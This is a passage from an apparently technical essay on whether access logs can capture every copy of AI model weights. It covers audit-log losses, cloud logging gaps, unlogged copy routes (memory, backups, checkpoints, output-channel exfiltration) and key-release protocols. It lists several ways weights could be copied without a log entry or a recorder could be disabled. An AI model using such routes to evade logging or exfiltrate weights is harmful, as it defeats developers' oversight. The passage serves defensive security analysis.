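In a cloud service, the program sends its request over a network and the service writes the record, but the later steps are similar. Inclusion and consistency proofs cover only records that reach the last step.

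### Reads that the rules leave out

Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that administrators set audit systems to record few types of event because recording slows the system down, so many events never generate a record. Even Nitro, the 2025 system that encrypts its integrity tags, monitors only 68 chosen system calls.

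The large cloud providers have long left logging of individual reads off by default. Amazon's CloudTrail records management actions, such as deleting a storage bucket, but records reads of the files inside only if the customer turns that on. Google Cloud leaves its data-access logs off for most services, with BigQuery as the main exception. Azure Storage doesn't log individual reads until the customer sets up logging. These logs can be very large, and customers usually pay for the extra volume. A developer who kept a weight file in cloud storage with the default settings could have a full record of who changed the storage settings but no record of who downloaded the file.

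### Records dropped under load

A buffer can hold only so many records. If programs generate *r* events per second and the collector can process only *c*, then once the buffer is full the recorder loses a fraction

```
1 − c/r
```

of the events. A larger buffer postpones the loss but does not reduce this fraction.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, measured how many events three widely used Linux tools lost. Their test script started one process per processor core, and each process made system calls at an adjustable rate for 30 seconds. They compared the number of events generated with the number processed. Sysdig lost about a third of the events on one core and nearly all of them on 32, because a single thread collects events from all the cores. Linux Audit, the system's own tool, dropped nearly all events once the script reached 1% of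 its top speed.

They also staged 120 intrusions for each tool on a busy test server. With the server's default settings, Sysdig and Linux Audit recorded nothing about the intruder's connection in any of the 120 attempts, and LTTng missed it in 107.

Newer tools lose much less. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues ran seven demanding workloads 30 times each on machines with 36 logical cores and measured the share of log data each logging system discarded. eAudit lost at most 4.9% and Nitro at most 2.2%. QuickLog2, which adds tamper detection to Linux Audit, lost between 31% and 98%.

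| Tool | Test | Share lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | Flood of system calls, 1 core | 31–33% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Sysdig | Flood of system calls, 32 cores | 98.5–98.9% | Jiang and colleagues |
| LTTng | Flood of system calls, 32 cores | about 60–72% | Jiang and colleagues |
| NoDrop | Flood of system calls, 1 to 32 cores | 0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| QuickLog2 | Seven heavy workloads | 31–98% | Zhao and colleagues |
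| eAudit | Seven heavy workloads | 0–4.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| eAudit with added integrity tags | Seven heavy workloads | 10–52% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Nitro | Seven heavy workloads | 0–2.2% | Zhao and colleagues |

The researchers added integrity tags to eAudit themselves, to test whether protection could simply be added to an existing system. On a simulated mail server, the tags raised eAudit's losses from 1.9% to 36%. Computing a tag for every record slowed the recorder, so protecting the log's integrity made the log less complete.

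All these tests used deliberately heavy loads. Seven reads of a weight file in a week would not overload a recorder, but a recorder often logs events from every program on the machine, so the record of one read may have to share the buffer with thousands of unrelated records. A developer can avoid most of this crowding by having the recorder discard irrelevant events before they enter the buffer.

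### Records removed before they are protected

An intruder who gains full control of a machine can delete records that are still in the buffer. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) found that a record took 25 to 250 milliseconds to get from the system call to the log. Earlier secure logs were designed on the assumption that an event was protected from the moment it happened. To close this gap, the paper introduces KennyLoggings, which attaches integrity tags before records enter the buffer. The abstract reports an overhead of 8% to 11% on programs that generate many records.

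That figure does not hold for busy servers. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar measured overheads of around 10% for KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 when they reproduced the original papers' light workloads. Under heavier workloads, the two systems slowed programs by a factor of 6 to 10 on one core, and the overhead reached about 3,000% on eight cores. Another approach, copying each record into protected memory as soon as it is created, slowed programs by up to 52.6% in tests reported in *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024).

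Mishra and Sekar also found that under heavy load, records waited unprotected for 1 to 10 seconds in Sysdig and Linux Audit, two tools that are easy to install. For comparison, the three fastest of 15 recent techniques for taking control of a Linux machine needed 8 to 15 milliseconds, including the time to shut down the logger.

eAudit had the opposite problem. Its records waited about 100 milliseconds on a busy machine, but on an idle one they waited close to 10 seconds on average and occasionally almost 100. The researchers discovered this by accident, when a script failed to start the workload. Each core kept its own small store of records and checked whether to empty it only when that core made another system call, so records on an idle core could sit there for a long time. In their own system, WinSeal, active cores empty the stores of idle ones, and the wait stays below 10 milliseconds.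 WinSeal sends the records straight to a remote server. It slowed programs by 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection as well.

How much the delay matters depends on what the intruder is doing. A 500-gigabyte weight file takes nearly seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the recorder is working when the copying starts, the record that the file was opened should be out of the intruder's reach long before the copying finishes. But an intruder who already controls the machine can stop the recorder before opening the file. The records most at risk are therefore those of the break-in, which investigators might have used to determine when to stop trusting the log.

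### Records lost on the way to the log

In September 2024 Microsoft lost security logs from several of its cloud services. In a customer notice quoted by Business Insider, Microsoft blamed a bug in an internal monitoring agent, a program that uploads log data to a central platform. Some agents malfunctioned between 2 and 19 September. According to Microsoft's explanation as reported by CISO2CISO, the bug blocked uploads by causing a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for one another indefinitely. The agents kept storing records on their own machines, but if that storage filled up before a restart, new records permanently overwrote the oldest ones.

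According to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and used restarts as a workaround, but by Microsoft's own dates the malfunction continued for another two weeks. The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to look for attacks. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had fixed the fault by rolling back a change to the service, and that it had informed all affected customers. It said the bug was unrelated to a security breach. Customers could not use the missing logs to check whether anyone had broken in during those weeks.

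A Merkle tree built from these logs would have grown more slowly than usual, and an attentive reader might have noticed this, but the loss affected only some agents.

WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) reports a smaller failure of this kind. A task delivering Microsoft 365 data to the company's monitoring service stopped working correctly on 24 January 2026, and WatchGuard fixed it on 26 January, after more than 56 hours. Microsoft's built-in alerts kept working, so only some of the monitoring was lost.

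### Records that leave out the file

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can open a company's documents to answer questions. The audit log should show which file it used, but on 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that for some requests the log did not. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes the log as empty in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) states more precisely that Copilot's activity produced an audit event without the file's name. heise online's *AI assistant* likewise describes an empty log entry.

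A log entry that lacks the necessary detail is little better than no entry for an investigator who wants to know who read a particular file. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a log covers an action and whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it. The paper proves that if every relevant record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, however many events the log contains.

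Korman found the flaw by accident while generating audit records to test his company's product, and concluded that ordinary users must have caused the same gap by chance. Michael Bargury of the company Zenity had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August, but told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, saying that the fix would reach customers automatically. The fix protected later records, but customers still had incomplete logs from before August, and Microsoft had not told them to distrust those logs.

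Copilot Studio, a related Microsoft product that companies use to build their own AI agents, had a wider logging gap at about the same time. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a test in which researchers carried out the administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged, waited 24 hours and searched for the records. Four kinds of action had left none. These included changing an agent's sign-in requirements and switching off the log of its conversations, so someone with editing rights could have exposed an agent's data without leaving a record of either change.

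The gap lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. All four kinds of record appeared in Datadog's tests in October, but by November two had stopped appearing reliably. Microsoft promised another fix for January, and in March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog was still seeing the problem when it published its account that month. Datadog had originally reported a fifth missing record, but Microsoft replied that this one was logging as intended and updated its documentation to say so.

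People made both discoveries by performing an action and then looking for its record. A developer can test an access log the same way, by reading the weight file at known times and checking for a record of each read. One successful test is weak evidence, though, because Datadog's missing records came back and then disappeared again.

### Failing closed

A system fails open if people can still reach the data when the recorder stops, and fails closed if access stops too. Microsoft wrote in its notice about the 2024 loss that the bug "did not impact the uptime of any customer-facing services", which means the services failed open. If Entra had refused every sign-in whose record it could not upload, affected customers could not have signed in, but Microsoft would have heard about the bug almost immediately.

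Administrators can set Linux Audit to halt the machine when it cannot write records. Jiang and colleagues tested a less drastic approach, modifying Sysdig to pause any process whose buffer was full until the collector caught up. The modified tool lost no events, but a web application on the same server, with its own fixed allowance of processor time, lost up to 83.7% of its performance, compared with 40.1% under ordinary Sysdig. Without fixed allowances, the server handled 34,000 packets a second without auditing and only 15,000 with the modified tool. An attacker can therefore disrupt such a service by overloading the recorder.

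The NoDrop auditing system makes each thread (a sequence of instructions within a program) process its own records. A thread that fills its buffer has to stop and empty it, while the others carry on. NoDrop slowed programs by 6.6% on average compared with Linux without auditing. It still writes the record after the kernel has carried out the call, so a crash between the two steps could lose the record of a read that took place. Writing the record first avoids this loss but occasionally produces records of reads that never happened.

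Nian and colleagues report that checking and recording an AI agent's action before it takes place adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. This delay is negligible for a server that takes minutes to load a model, but adding the same delay to every system call on a busy machine would be unworkable. One of Mishra and Sekar's workloads produces 96,000 events per second, so handling the calls one at a time would take about 13 minutes for each second of work.

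Failing closed also blocks access to the weights whenever the recorder itself breaks down. If the recorder is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the storage system, this adds almost nine hours of blocked access a year. A model already in a server's memory would keep running, but new servers could not start and a crashed one could not recover. A second recorder that can take over would cut the expected outage to about half a minute a year if the two fail independently. Two copies of the same software might well fail together, though, because a bug like Microsoft's could stop both.

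The benefit depends on which confirmation the system waits for. In 2024 the agents' local storage accepted the records that Microsoft later lost, so a system that waited only for the local write would have kept allowing access. Waiting for a remote server to confirm receipt would have stopped access until the uploads worked again. Waiting for a tree head with witness signatures also confirms that the record was submitted and published, and in Valsorda's key directory collecting those signatures takes less than a second. The system would still have to check the entry's contents, because a log will accept and confirm an entry that omits the file name.

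## Where copies of model weights can be made without an entry

A recorder can hold back every read until witnesses have signed the entry, but it protects only the route it is on. In the running example, that route leads to one file on one storage system. The same weights are also in other files and in the memory of other machines, and somebody could copy them from any of these places.

Suppose the storage system keeps two replicas of the file at other sites in case the first site fails. By the end of the week, ten complete copies exist: the original, two replicas, one backup, five in servers' memory and one on the test team's machine. All ten are legitimate, but the access log records only reads of the original.

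The life of a set of weights runs from the files saved during training to the disposal of old drives. In between, servers load the weights into main memory and pass them on to their accelerators. At each stage a different component, or none, would record a copy:

| Stage | What would record a copy | Who could copy without that record | Evidence that may remain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Storage system, if its rules cover these files | Administrators of the training machines | The training program's list of saved files |
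| Main storage and replicas | Storage service at each site | Administrators of the disks beneath the service | Traffic between sites, administrators' logins |
| Backups | Backup software | Backup administrators, anyone holding the backup media | Inventory of media, traffic from the backup system |
| Server's main memory | Usually nothing | The server's administrators, programs with enough privileges | Outgoing traffic, list of programs that ran |
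| Accelerator memory | Usually nothing | The same people and programs | Job scheduler's records |
| Retired drives | Nothing | Whoever has the drive | Serial numbers, certificates of destruction |

### Training leaves many weight files

During training, the accelerators hold the model's weights in memory and adjust them at every step. The training program regularly saves the weights in a checkpoint, a file from which it can resume after a crash. A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 360 of them. A checkpoint from the last few days may be nearly as capable as the final version, but an access log that covers only the final file will not record anyone copying the checkpoint.

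Developers delete many checkpoints, but not always all of them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), warns about files left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to be temporary. The security team may not know these exist, and so may not have arranged to log them.

A large developer also has to keep track of more than one model. Anthropic said it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used one of these, Model 2, heavily for coding and other internal work, so its weights were on servers too.

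Some training methods also copy weights without using a file. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grading process scores them, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the weights. Separate servers often produce the answers, and the training program can send each new version of the weights to those servers directly over the network. These copies bypass the storage system, so its log has no entry for them.

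### Beneath the storage service

A storage service can log each request for a named file. The file is stored as blocks of data on disks, and an administrator of those disks can copy the blocks without requesting the file from the service. Programs that create replicas often copy blocks directly too, so the access log may have no entry even for a replica that everybody knows about.

If the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on another system, a thief who copies only the storage blocks can't use them. The developer then has to monitor access to the key as well as the file.

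Some copies belong to other organisations. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights, and in one of them a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. That organisation has its own administrators, backups and logs, so the developer's log may show a single transfer to it and nothing afterwards.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later the weights were circulating online. In 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models. A complete log of transfers to researchers and customers would not have included the copies that recipients made afterwards.

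### A backup is a second source

Record d6 in the access log shows the backup program reading the weight file. The auditor confirms that a backup was due that night and accepts the record. After that, somebody can restore the weights from the backup without touching the original, so the access log gets no entry. The backup software may log the restore, but often a different team runs it, with its own accounts and rules about what to record. If someone copies the backup's underlying files or takes the tape, the backup software's log has no entry either.

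Backups also outlast the original. If a developer backs up the weights every week and keeps each backup for 12 weeks, 12 copies exist at any time, and the newest survives for almost three months after the developer deletes the original. An employee who has lost access to the main storage system may still be able to reach the backups.

Companies have left backups of other data poorly protected. One of RAND's examples is Uber, which kept backups of databases containing user data in a less secure environment, where attackers found them. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys. A thief could get the key to an encrypted weight file from a backup like that, even if the backup didn't include the file itself.

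A developer could reduce this risk by keeping no backups of weights, but few would accept the chance of losing a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It is more practical to encrypt the backups with a key the backup team does not hold, and to record every restore in the same append-only log as the other reads.

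### One logged load, any number of copies

Record d2 shows a server loading the weights when it started. The kernel handled that read, so the recorder could log it. Once the weights are in main memory, a program can read them with ordinary processor instructions, without going through the kernel. If the program then saves them under another name or sends them to another machine, a recorder that monitors only the original file will not record the copy.

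Logging every read from memory would not help detect copying, because accelerators read the weights repeatedly to generate text. If a 500-gigabyte model uses all its weights at each step and takes 20 steps a second, the accelerators read 10 terabytes a second in normal use. Copying the weights adds one more read of the same memory. A recorder is more likely to detect the copy when the data leave the machine.

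Servers can also copy weights to each other for legitimate reasons. To start a large service faster, one server may read the file from storage and send it to the others, so that a hundred servers have the weights after a single logged read. Other copies are by-products of maintenance. When a program running a model crashes, the operating system may save the contents of its memory, which can include the weights, to a file so that engineers can look for the fault. On shared hardware, the software that manages virtual machines can save or move an entire virtual machine, including any weights in its memory.

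The weights go from main memory to the accelerators. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 500-gigabyte model must be split across at least seven. The scheduler that assigns work to the chips records which programs ran where, but not what they read. RAND mentions LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program obtain another's data, possibly including model weights, from the memory of an accelerator they shared. Encrypted memory can protect weights even from a server's administrators, though this also depends on the hardware working as intended.

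If the access log is complete for reads of the original, it shows which machines received the weights directly, and investigators can start their search with those machines. But it can't establish a maximum number of copies. The eighth copy could have come from the server in d2 days after that record, and so could a ninth and a tenth.

### Drives that leave the building

Main memory and accelerator memory lose their contents soon after the power goes off, but drives keep theirs. Data centres regularly replace drives that are old or faulty. Once a drive is out of its machine, anyone who has it can connect it to another computer, where the developer's recorder will not be running.

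RAND cites several companies that failed to destroy data on hard drives they threw away. If a discarded drive held only encrypted data, destroying the key is enough. Otherwise, the developer has to erase or shred the drive and match its serial number against the inventory. Britain's voluntary AI security code also calls for secure disposal of data, according to AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). A certificate of destruction shows that the drive was destroyed, but not whether someone copied it first.

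### Emergency access

Many companies give a few people emergency access, often called "break glass" access. Experts told RAND that certain operations or legal staff may be able to obtain every relevant encryption key, even where several layers of protection stop everyone else. This particularly worries RAND because it bypasses so many defences at once and because some of these departments know little about technology.

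A developer can require two people to approve emergency access and have the system write an entry for each use. But emergency access exists for times when the normal systems have failed, and the recorder may be one of them. The developer therefore has to choose whether to allow emergency access without an entry or block it when the recorder is down.

For its highest security level, RAND recommends having no way to recover lost keys and no alternative way to access the weights. This removes the unlogged route to the weights, but a developer who loses the keys also loses access to the encrypted weights.

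### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

RAND's study draws on interviews with more than 30 security and AI experts. It groups 38 ways to steal weights into nine classes, which would leave different traces in an access log.

Someone who steals an employee's password or bribes the employee may leave a normal entry under an authorised name. The log is then complete, but the auditor still has to find out what happened to the data after the read. Unauthorised code on a server that already holds the weights, physical theft and network eavesdropping may leave no entry. An intruder who undermines the access control system may also control what it records. In a supply-chain attack, the compromised product could be the recorder itself. RAND's other two classes are ways around the main security system, such as configuration mistakes, poorly protected extra copies and neglected ways of logging in,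 and attacks specific to AI, including theft through a model's answers.

The study also defines five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers. Several of the measures affect how much an access log can show:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that bear on an access log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | An access log or audit trail |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Logs of all sensitive interactions, control of copies across the network |
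| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central management of weight storage, interfaces that make copying harder |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their operations | Hardware protection for monitoring logs, hardware limits on output |
| 5 | The most capable states, even in most top-priority operations | Fully isolated storage outside production, supervised access for everyone |

RAND advises developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. One forgotten copy is enough to defeat otherwise strong security. Centralising also leaves a developer with fewer ways of copying the weights to list before claiming that a log is complete.

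The other main recommendation is to narrow the interfaces. RAND notes that most people who use a model do not need flexible access to its full weights. In the running example, the test team copied the file to its own machine, which produced record d4. It could instead have sent its test questions to an existing server and received only the answers. Without that copy, the log would have had one fewer entry, and investigators would have had one fewer machine to search.

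The experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Narrow interfaces make a cut less disruptive, because people can keep using a model without being able to copy it.

Isolation is also hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that automated tests of classified networks, which should have no connection to the internet, detected unintended communication about 300 times a year. The benchmark for level 4 therefore includes regular attempts by the developer to get weights out of its own systems. These attempts can reveal unlisted routes, but only those that someone thinks to try.

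### Theft through a model's own outputs

A model in service sends out answers all day, and an intruder who controls one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility. The request log might contain every question and answer, but the access log would show only the server's normal loading of the weights at start-up.

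The time needed to steal a model's weights by hiding them in its responses depends on how much data the service normally sends out. In Rinberg and colleagues' example, a service sends out about 1 terabyte a day and an intruder wants a 1-terabyte model. If all that traffic could carry stolen data, the theft would take about a day. They estimate that rerunning the model on a separate system to check whether it would have produced the responses would lengthen the theft to more than 200 days. By then the developer may have caught the intruder, or the model may be out of date.

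Hardware limits on output also slow the theft, but the developer has to limit the total output of the whole service. Suppose each server can send out at most 1 gigabyte a day. An intruder would need 1,000 days to copy the terabyte from one server, but an intruder who controlled 10,000 servers could take a different piece from each and finish in under two and a half hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

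A customer may be able to copy weights without breaking in, because each answer carries some information about the weights that produced it. Researchers have used normal customer access to work out one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

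In distillation, someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models. A distilled model has different weights from the original, so nobody has copied the original file. A log of access to that file would therefore be complete without an entry for distillation, even though the developer has lost some of what it wanted to protect.

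Distillation is more likely to leave evidence in the request log, such as an unusual number of similar questions from related accounts, but requests there can also look legitimate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights, but the route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

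### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes commitments on protecting weights. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

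For weights they have not made public, signatories commit to keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". They also commit to managing access on all those devices, with alerts if anyone copies weights to "unmanaged devices". They are to encrypt weights during transport and storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. They may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory.

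Signatories also explicitly authorise the people and software that need access to the weights, and review these authorisations at least every six months. They limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

The registry would help an auditor, who needs a list of the places where copies are stored before checking whether each has a log. It should include backups, replicas and leftover checkpoints, because these are all stored copies. It cannot include a copy that the developer does not know about, and the wording does not clearly cover weights in a running server's memory.

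None of the listed security measures requires a record of every read. Signatories commit to monitoring their networks and devices for suspicious activity, but a developer could do this without keeping a complete access log. RAND's guidance, which the code cites as a relevant example, includes an access log or audit trail from level 1.

The code also gives a signatory five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach involving its model, including the theft of weights. That period starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, so it doesn't start if nobody notices the eighth copy.

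### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that a company at that level should be able to keep out criminal groups, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said the companies were "not even fully" at level 3.

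Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This seriously limits what the assessments can show about unlogged copies, because an outsider can hardly tell how many backups a company keeps or whether anyone records restores from them. The assessments could be too harsh or too generous on those points.

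But Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism. According to Faisal, it described its security in an August risk report as insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no developer of leading models meets that standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

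The published accounts do not list the level 3 measures the two companies lack, so they do not show whether either has centralised its copies or narrowed its interfaces. RAND introduces hardware protection for monitoring logs at level 4, so even a company fully at level 3 might not have it. Without it, a government's hackers might be able to interfere with the log as well as the weights.

Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

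For an access log, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters at least as much as that of foreign governments. Anthropic's safety policy has defined these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. They are the people best placed to copy weights from a server's memory after the log has correctly recorded that the weights were loaded.

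## Releasing decryption keys only after an entry is made

An insider who copies weights from a server's memory leaves no entry in the access log, and neither does a thief who takes a backup tape. The tape theft is easier to guard against, because the developer can encrypt the weights before storing them and keep the key in a separate service that releases it only after a request for it is logged. The tape is useless without the key, so the thief has to get it from a service that requires a log entry, much as someone with a forged certificate needs it accepted by a browser that requires proof of logging.

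Encryption also gives the developer less to watch. Copies of the weights are in many places, some of them forgotten, but a key is only 32 bytes long and can stay in one place. If every stored copy is encrypted, the log only has to cover the ways of getting the key.

### From request to key

A protocol of this kind can combine parts of several published designs. The developer encrypts the weight file and puts its key in the key service, which runs on tamper-resistant hardware. Each time a server needs the weights:

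1. The server writes and signs a request that names the file, the account and the machine. The request also contains a new random number and a public key for the reply.
2. The submitter sends the request to the log as a record.
3. The log operator adds the record and signs a new tree head, and witnesses countersign it.
4. The server sends the key service the request, the countersigned tree head, an inclusion proof for the record, and a consistency proof from the last tree head that the service accepted.
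5. The key service checks the signatures and both proofs. It also checks that the account has permission and that it has not answered this request before.
6. The service saves the new tree head and marks the request as answered. It then encrypts the file's key with the public key from the request and sends it to the server.
7. The server decrypts the weights and loads them.

If the service crashes during step 6, the log contains a request that never produced a key, and the server has to request the key again. There can therefore be more logged requests than released keys, but not fewer.

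The guarantee is that every release of a key by the service has an earlier record in the log. A dishonest log operator cannot get around this by dropping the record, because the server would then have no inclusion proof to show. The guarantee does depend on several assumptions:

- The key service follows the protocol, and nobody can extract the key from its hardware.
- Enough witnesses are honest that the key service and the log's readers see the same log. Otherwise the operator could show the record to the service and hide it from everyone else.
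- The hash function, the signatures and the encryption are secure.

The log records each release of the key, but not what people do with it afterwards. A server that has received the key can decrypt the file once or a hundred times, pass the weights to other servers, or save the key for next month, and the log will have one entry in each case.

### Keypad and the stolen laptop

Geambasu, John and colleagues (2011) built *Keypad*, a system like this for laptops and memory sticks. With ordinary disk encryption, if a thief finds the password, perhaps on a note stuck to the device, the owner never learns which files the thief read.

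Keypad encrypts each file on a laptop with a different key and stores the keys on a remote server. When a program opens a file, the laptop sends the server the file's identifier. The server writes the identifier and the time to its log, and only then returns the key, which the laptop erases soon afterwards. A thief who moves the disk to another computer still needs the server to get the keys. Once the owner reports the loss, the server can stop releasing them.

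An identifier means little to the owner, so a second service keeps each file's name and location. A thief might try to falsify these, for example by blocking the laptop's last update and then registering a tax return as a harmless download. Keypad prevents this by locking the file's key so that only someone who sends the server the file's true path can unlock it. A key service for weights could likewise refuse any request without the file's name, which was missing from Microsoft's Copilot records.

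Fetching a key for every read would be very slow on a mobile network, so Keypad keeps keys in the laptop's memory for a short time. Geambasu and colleagues measured the effect by compiling the Apache web server, which involved 75,744 reads and writes. When the laptop kept keys for 100 seconds, only 486 of these had to wait for the server. On a simulated 3G connection, keeping keys for 100 seconds instead of one second cut the compilation from 79 minutes to about nine. With further improvements, Keypad took 2.8% longer over a local network than the encrypted file system it was built on, and 2.7 times as long over 3G.

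These cached keys weaken the log. A thief who takes a running laptop may be able to extract them from memory and read the files without contacting the server. The owner therefore has to assume that the thief can read every file whose key the laptop fetched in the 100 seconds before the theft. The log still identifies those files, because if a key expires while a program is using it, the laptop has to request it again, which creates a new record. During 12 days of use by one of the researchers, the laptop held an average of 38 keys at a time.

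The same rule gives a much longer list for model weights. A server may run a model for three months without reloading it, keeping the weights in memory throughout. After a break-in, investigators would have to suspect every server that had loaded the weights and was still running, however old its record. Keypad is not designed to cover data that programs have already decrypted into their own memory, or malicious software on a laptop that the owner is still using.

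### Larch and the difference between a password and a signature

In 2022 the login company Okta feared that an intruder had reached 366 of its customers, but a three-month investigation found that the number was two. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites this case as a reason to keep a reliable record of logins. The paper's system, Larch, splits the secret for each of a user's accounts between the user's device and a log server, so neither can log in alone.

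To log in, the device sends the log server an encrypted record that names the website. For passwords and for FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, it adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the record is correctly formed without revealing the name. The server stores the record and then contributes its part of the secret, without ever learning which website the user is visiting. In tests, a login took 74 milliseconds with a password and 150 with FIDO2.

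How much the log covers depends on what the device ends up with. With a password, the device ends up with the password itself. An attacker who controls the device can save it and log in again later without the log server, so only the first login to each website is sure to leave a record. With FIDO2, the device and the log server jointly sign a new challenge from the website each time. The signature is no use for another login, so every login with that credential leaves a record. (Once inside, the attacker may be able to add a credential of their own and bypass Larch from then on.)

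Whoever receives the key to a weight file can use it again, like a password. The service could keep the key and decrypt the file itself, but it would then hand over the weights, which are just as reusable. To record every use, as with FIDO2, the hardware would have to keep both the key and the weights and return only the model's answers. The proposed secure weight module could work this way.

### Accountable decryption

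As a teenager, Mark Ryan did not want to tell his parents where he went in the evenings. They agreed that he would leave the details in a sealed envelope, which they could open if he failed to come home. If he came back on time, he could check that nobody had opened it. In *Making Decryption Accountable*, Ryan (2017) looks for a digital version of the envelope. Someone who has both an encrypted file and its key can decrypt the file without anybody noticing, so Ryan concludes that a hardware device has to guard the key.

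The device stores the decryption key, a signing key and the last root hash it has seen. It decrypts only if it receives an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the stored root hash to the new one. Steps 4 to 6 of the protocol above follow this design. As Ryan describes it, though, the device does not check whether a request is new. Someone could resubmit an old request with valid proofs and get the same decryption without adding another entry. This does not matter to a person who only wants to know whether anyone has opened the envelope. A developer who wants to count releases needs the random number in step 1 and the check for repeats in step 5.

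Ryan also had to deal with split views between the device and the users. The device cannot reliably take part in gossip, so Ryan gives it a second function. Anyone can send it a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date combined with the day's closing figure from a stock exchange, and the device signs that value together with its current root hash. Users can then check whether the device's log is consistent with theirs. If someone denies them access to the log or the device, they should assume the arrangement has failed.

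This comparison may happen after the decryption, but requiring witness signatures makes it happen first. *SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) suggests a similar rule for encrypted phone backups. Its hardware modules release parts of a backup key only after checking an inclusion proof for the recovery attempt. A user could also name outside auditors, and the modules would then complete a recovery only if those auditors had signed the latest summary of the log.

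Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) used the program ProVerif to prove the main property of accountable decryption in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*. The property concerns a secret that an honest person encrypts and somebody else later learns. If the person who encrypted it can then read the log and verify its proofs, the log contains a request to decrypt the secret. This holds even if the log operator is malicious, but the trustees, who hold the decryption key, must follow the rules.

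This property guarantees less for model weights than it seems to. Once the first server has loaded the weights, the log contains a request to decrypt them, so the property holds however many copies people make afterwards. It also assumes that the secret did not leak from whoever encrypted it, which here is the developer, who had the unencrypted weights throughout training.

### Which copies now leave an entry

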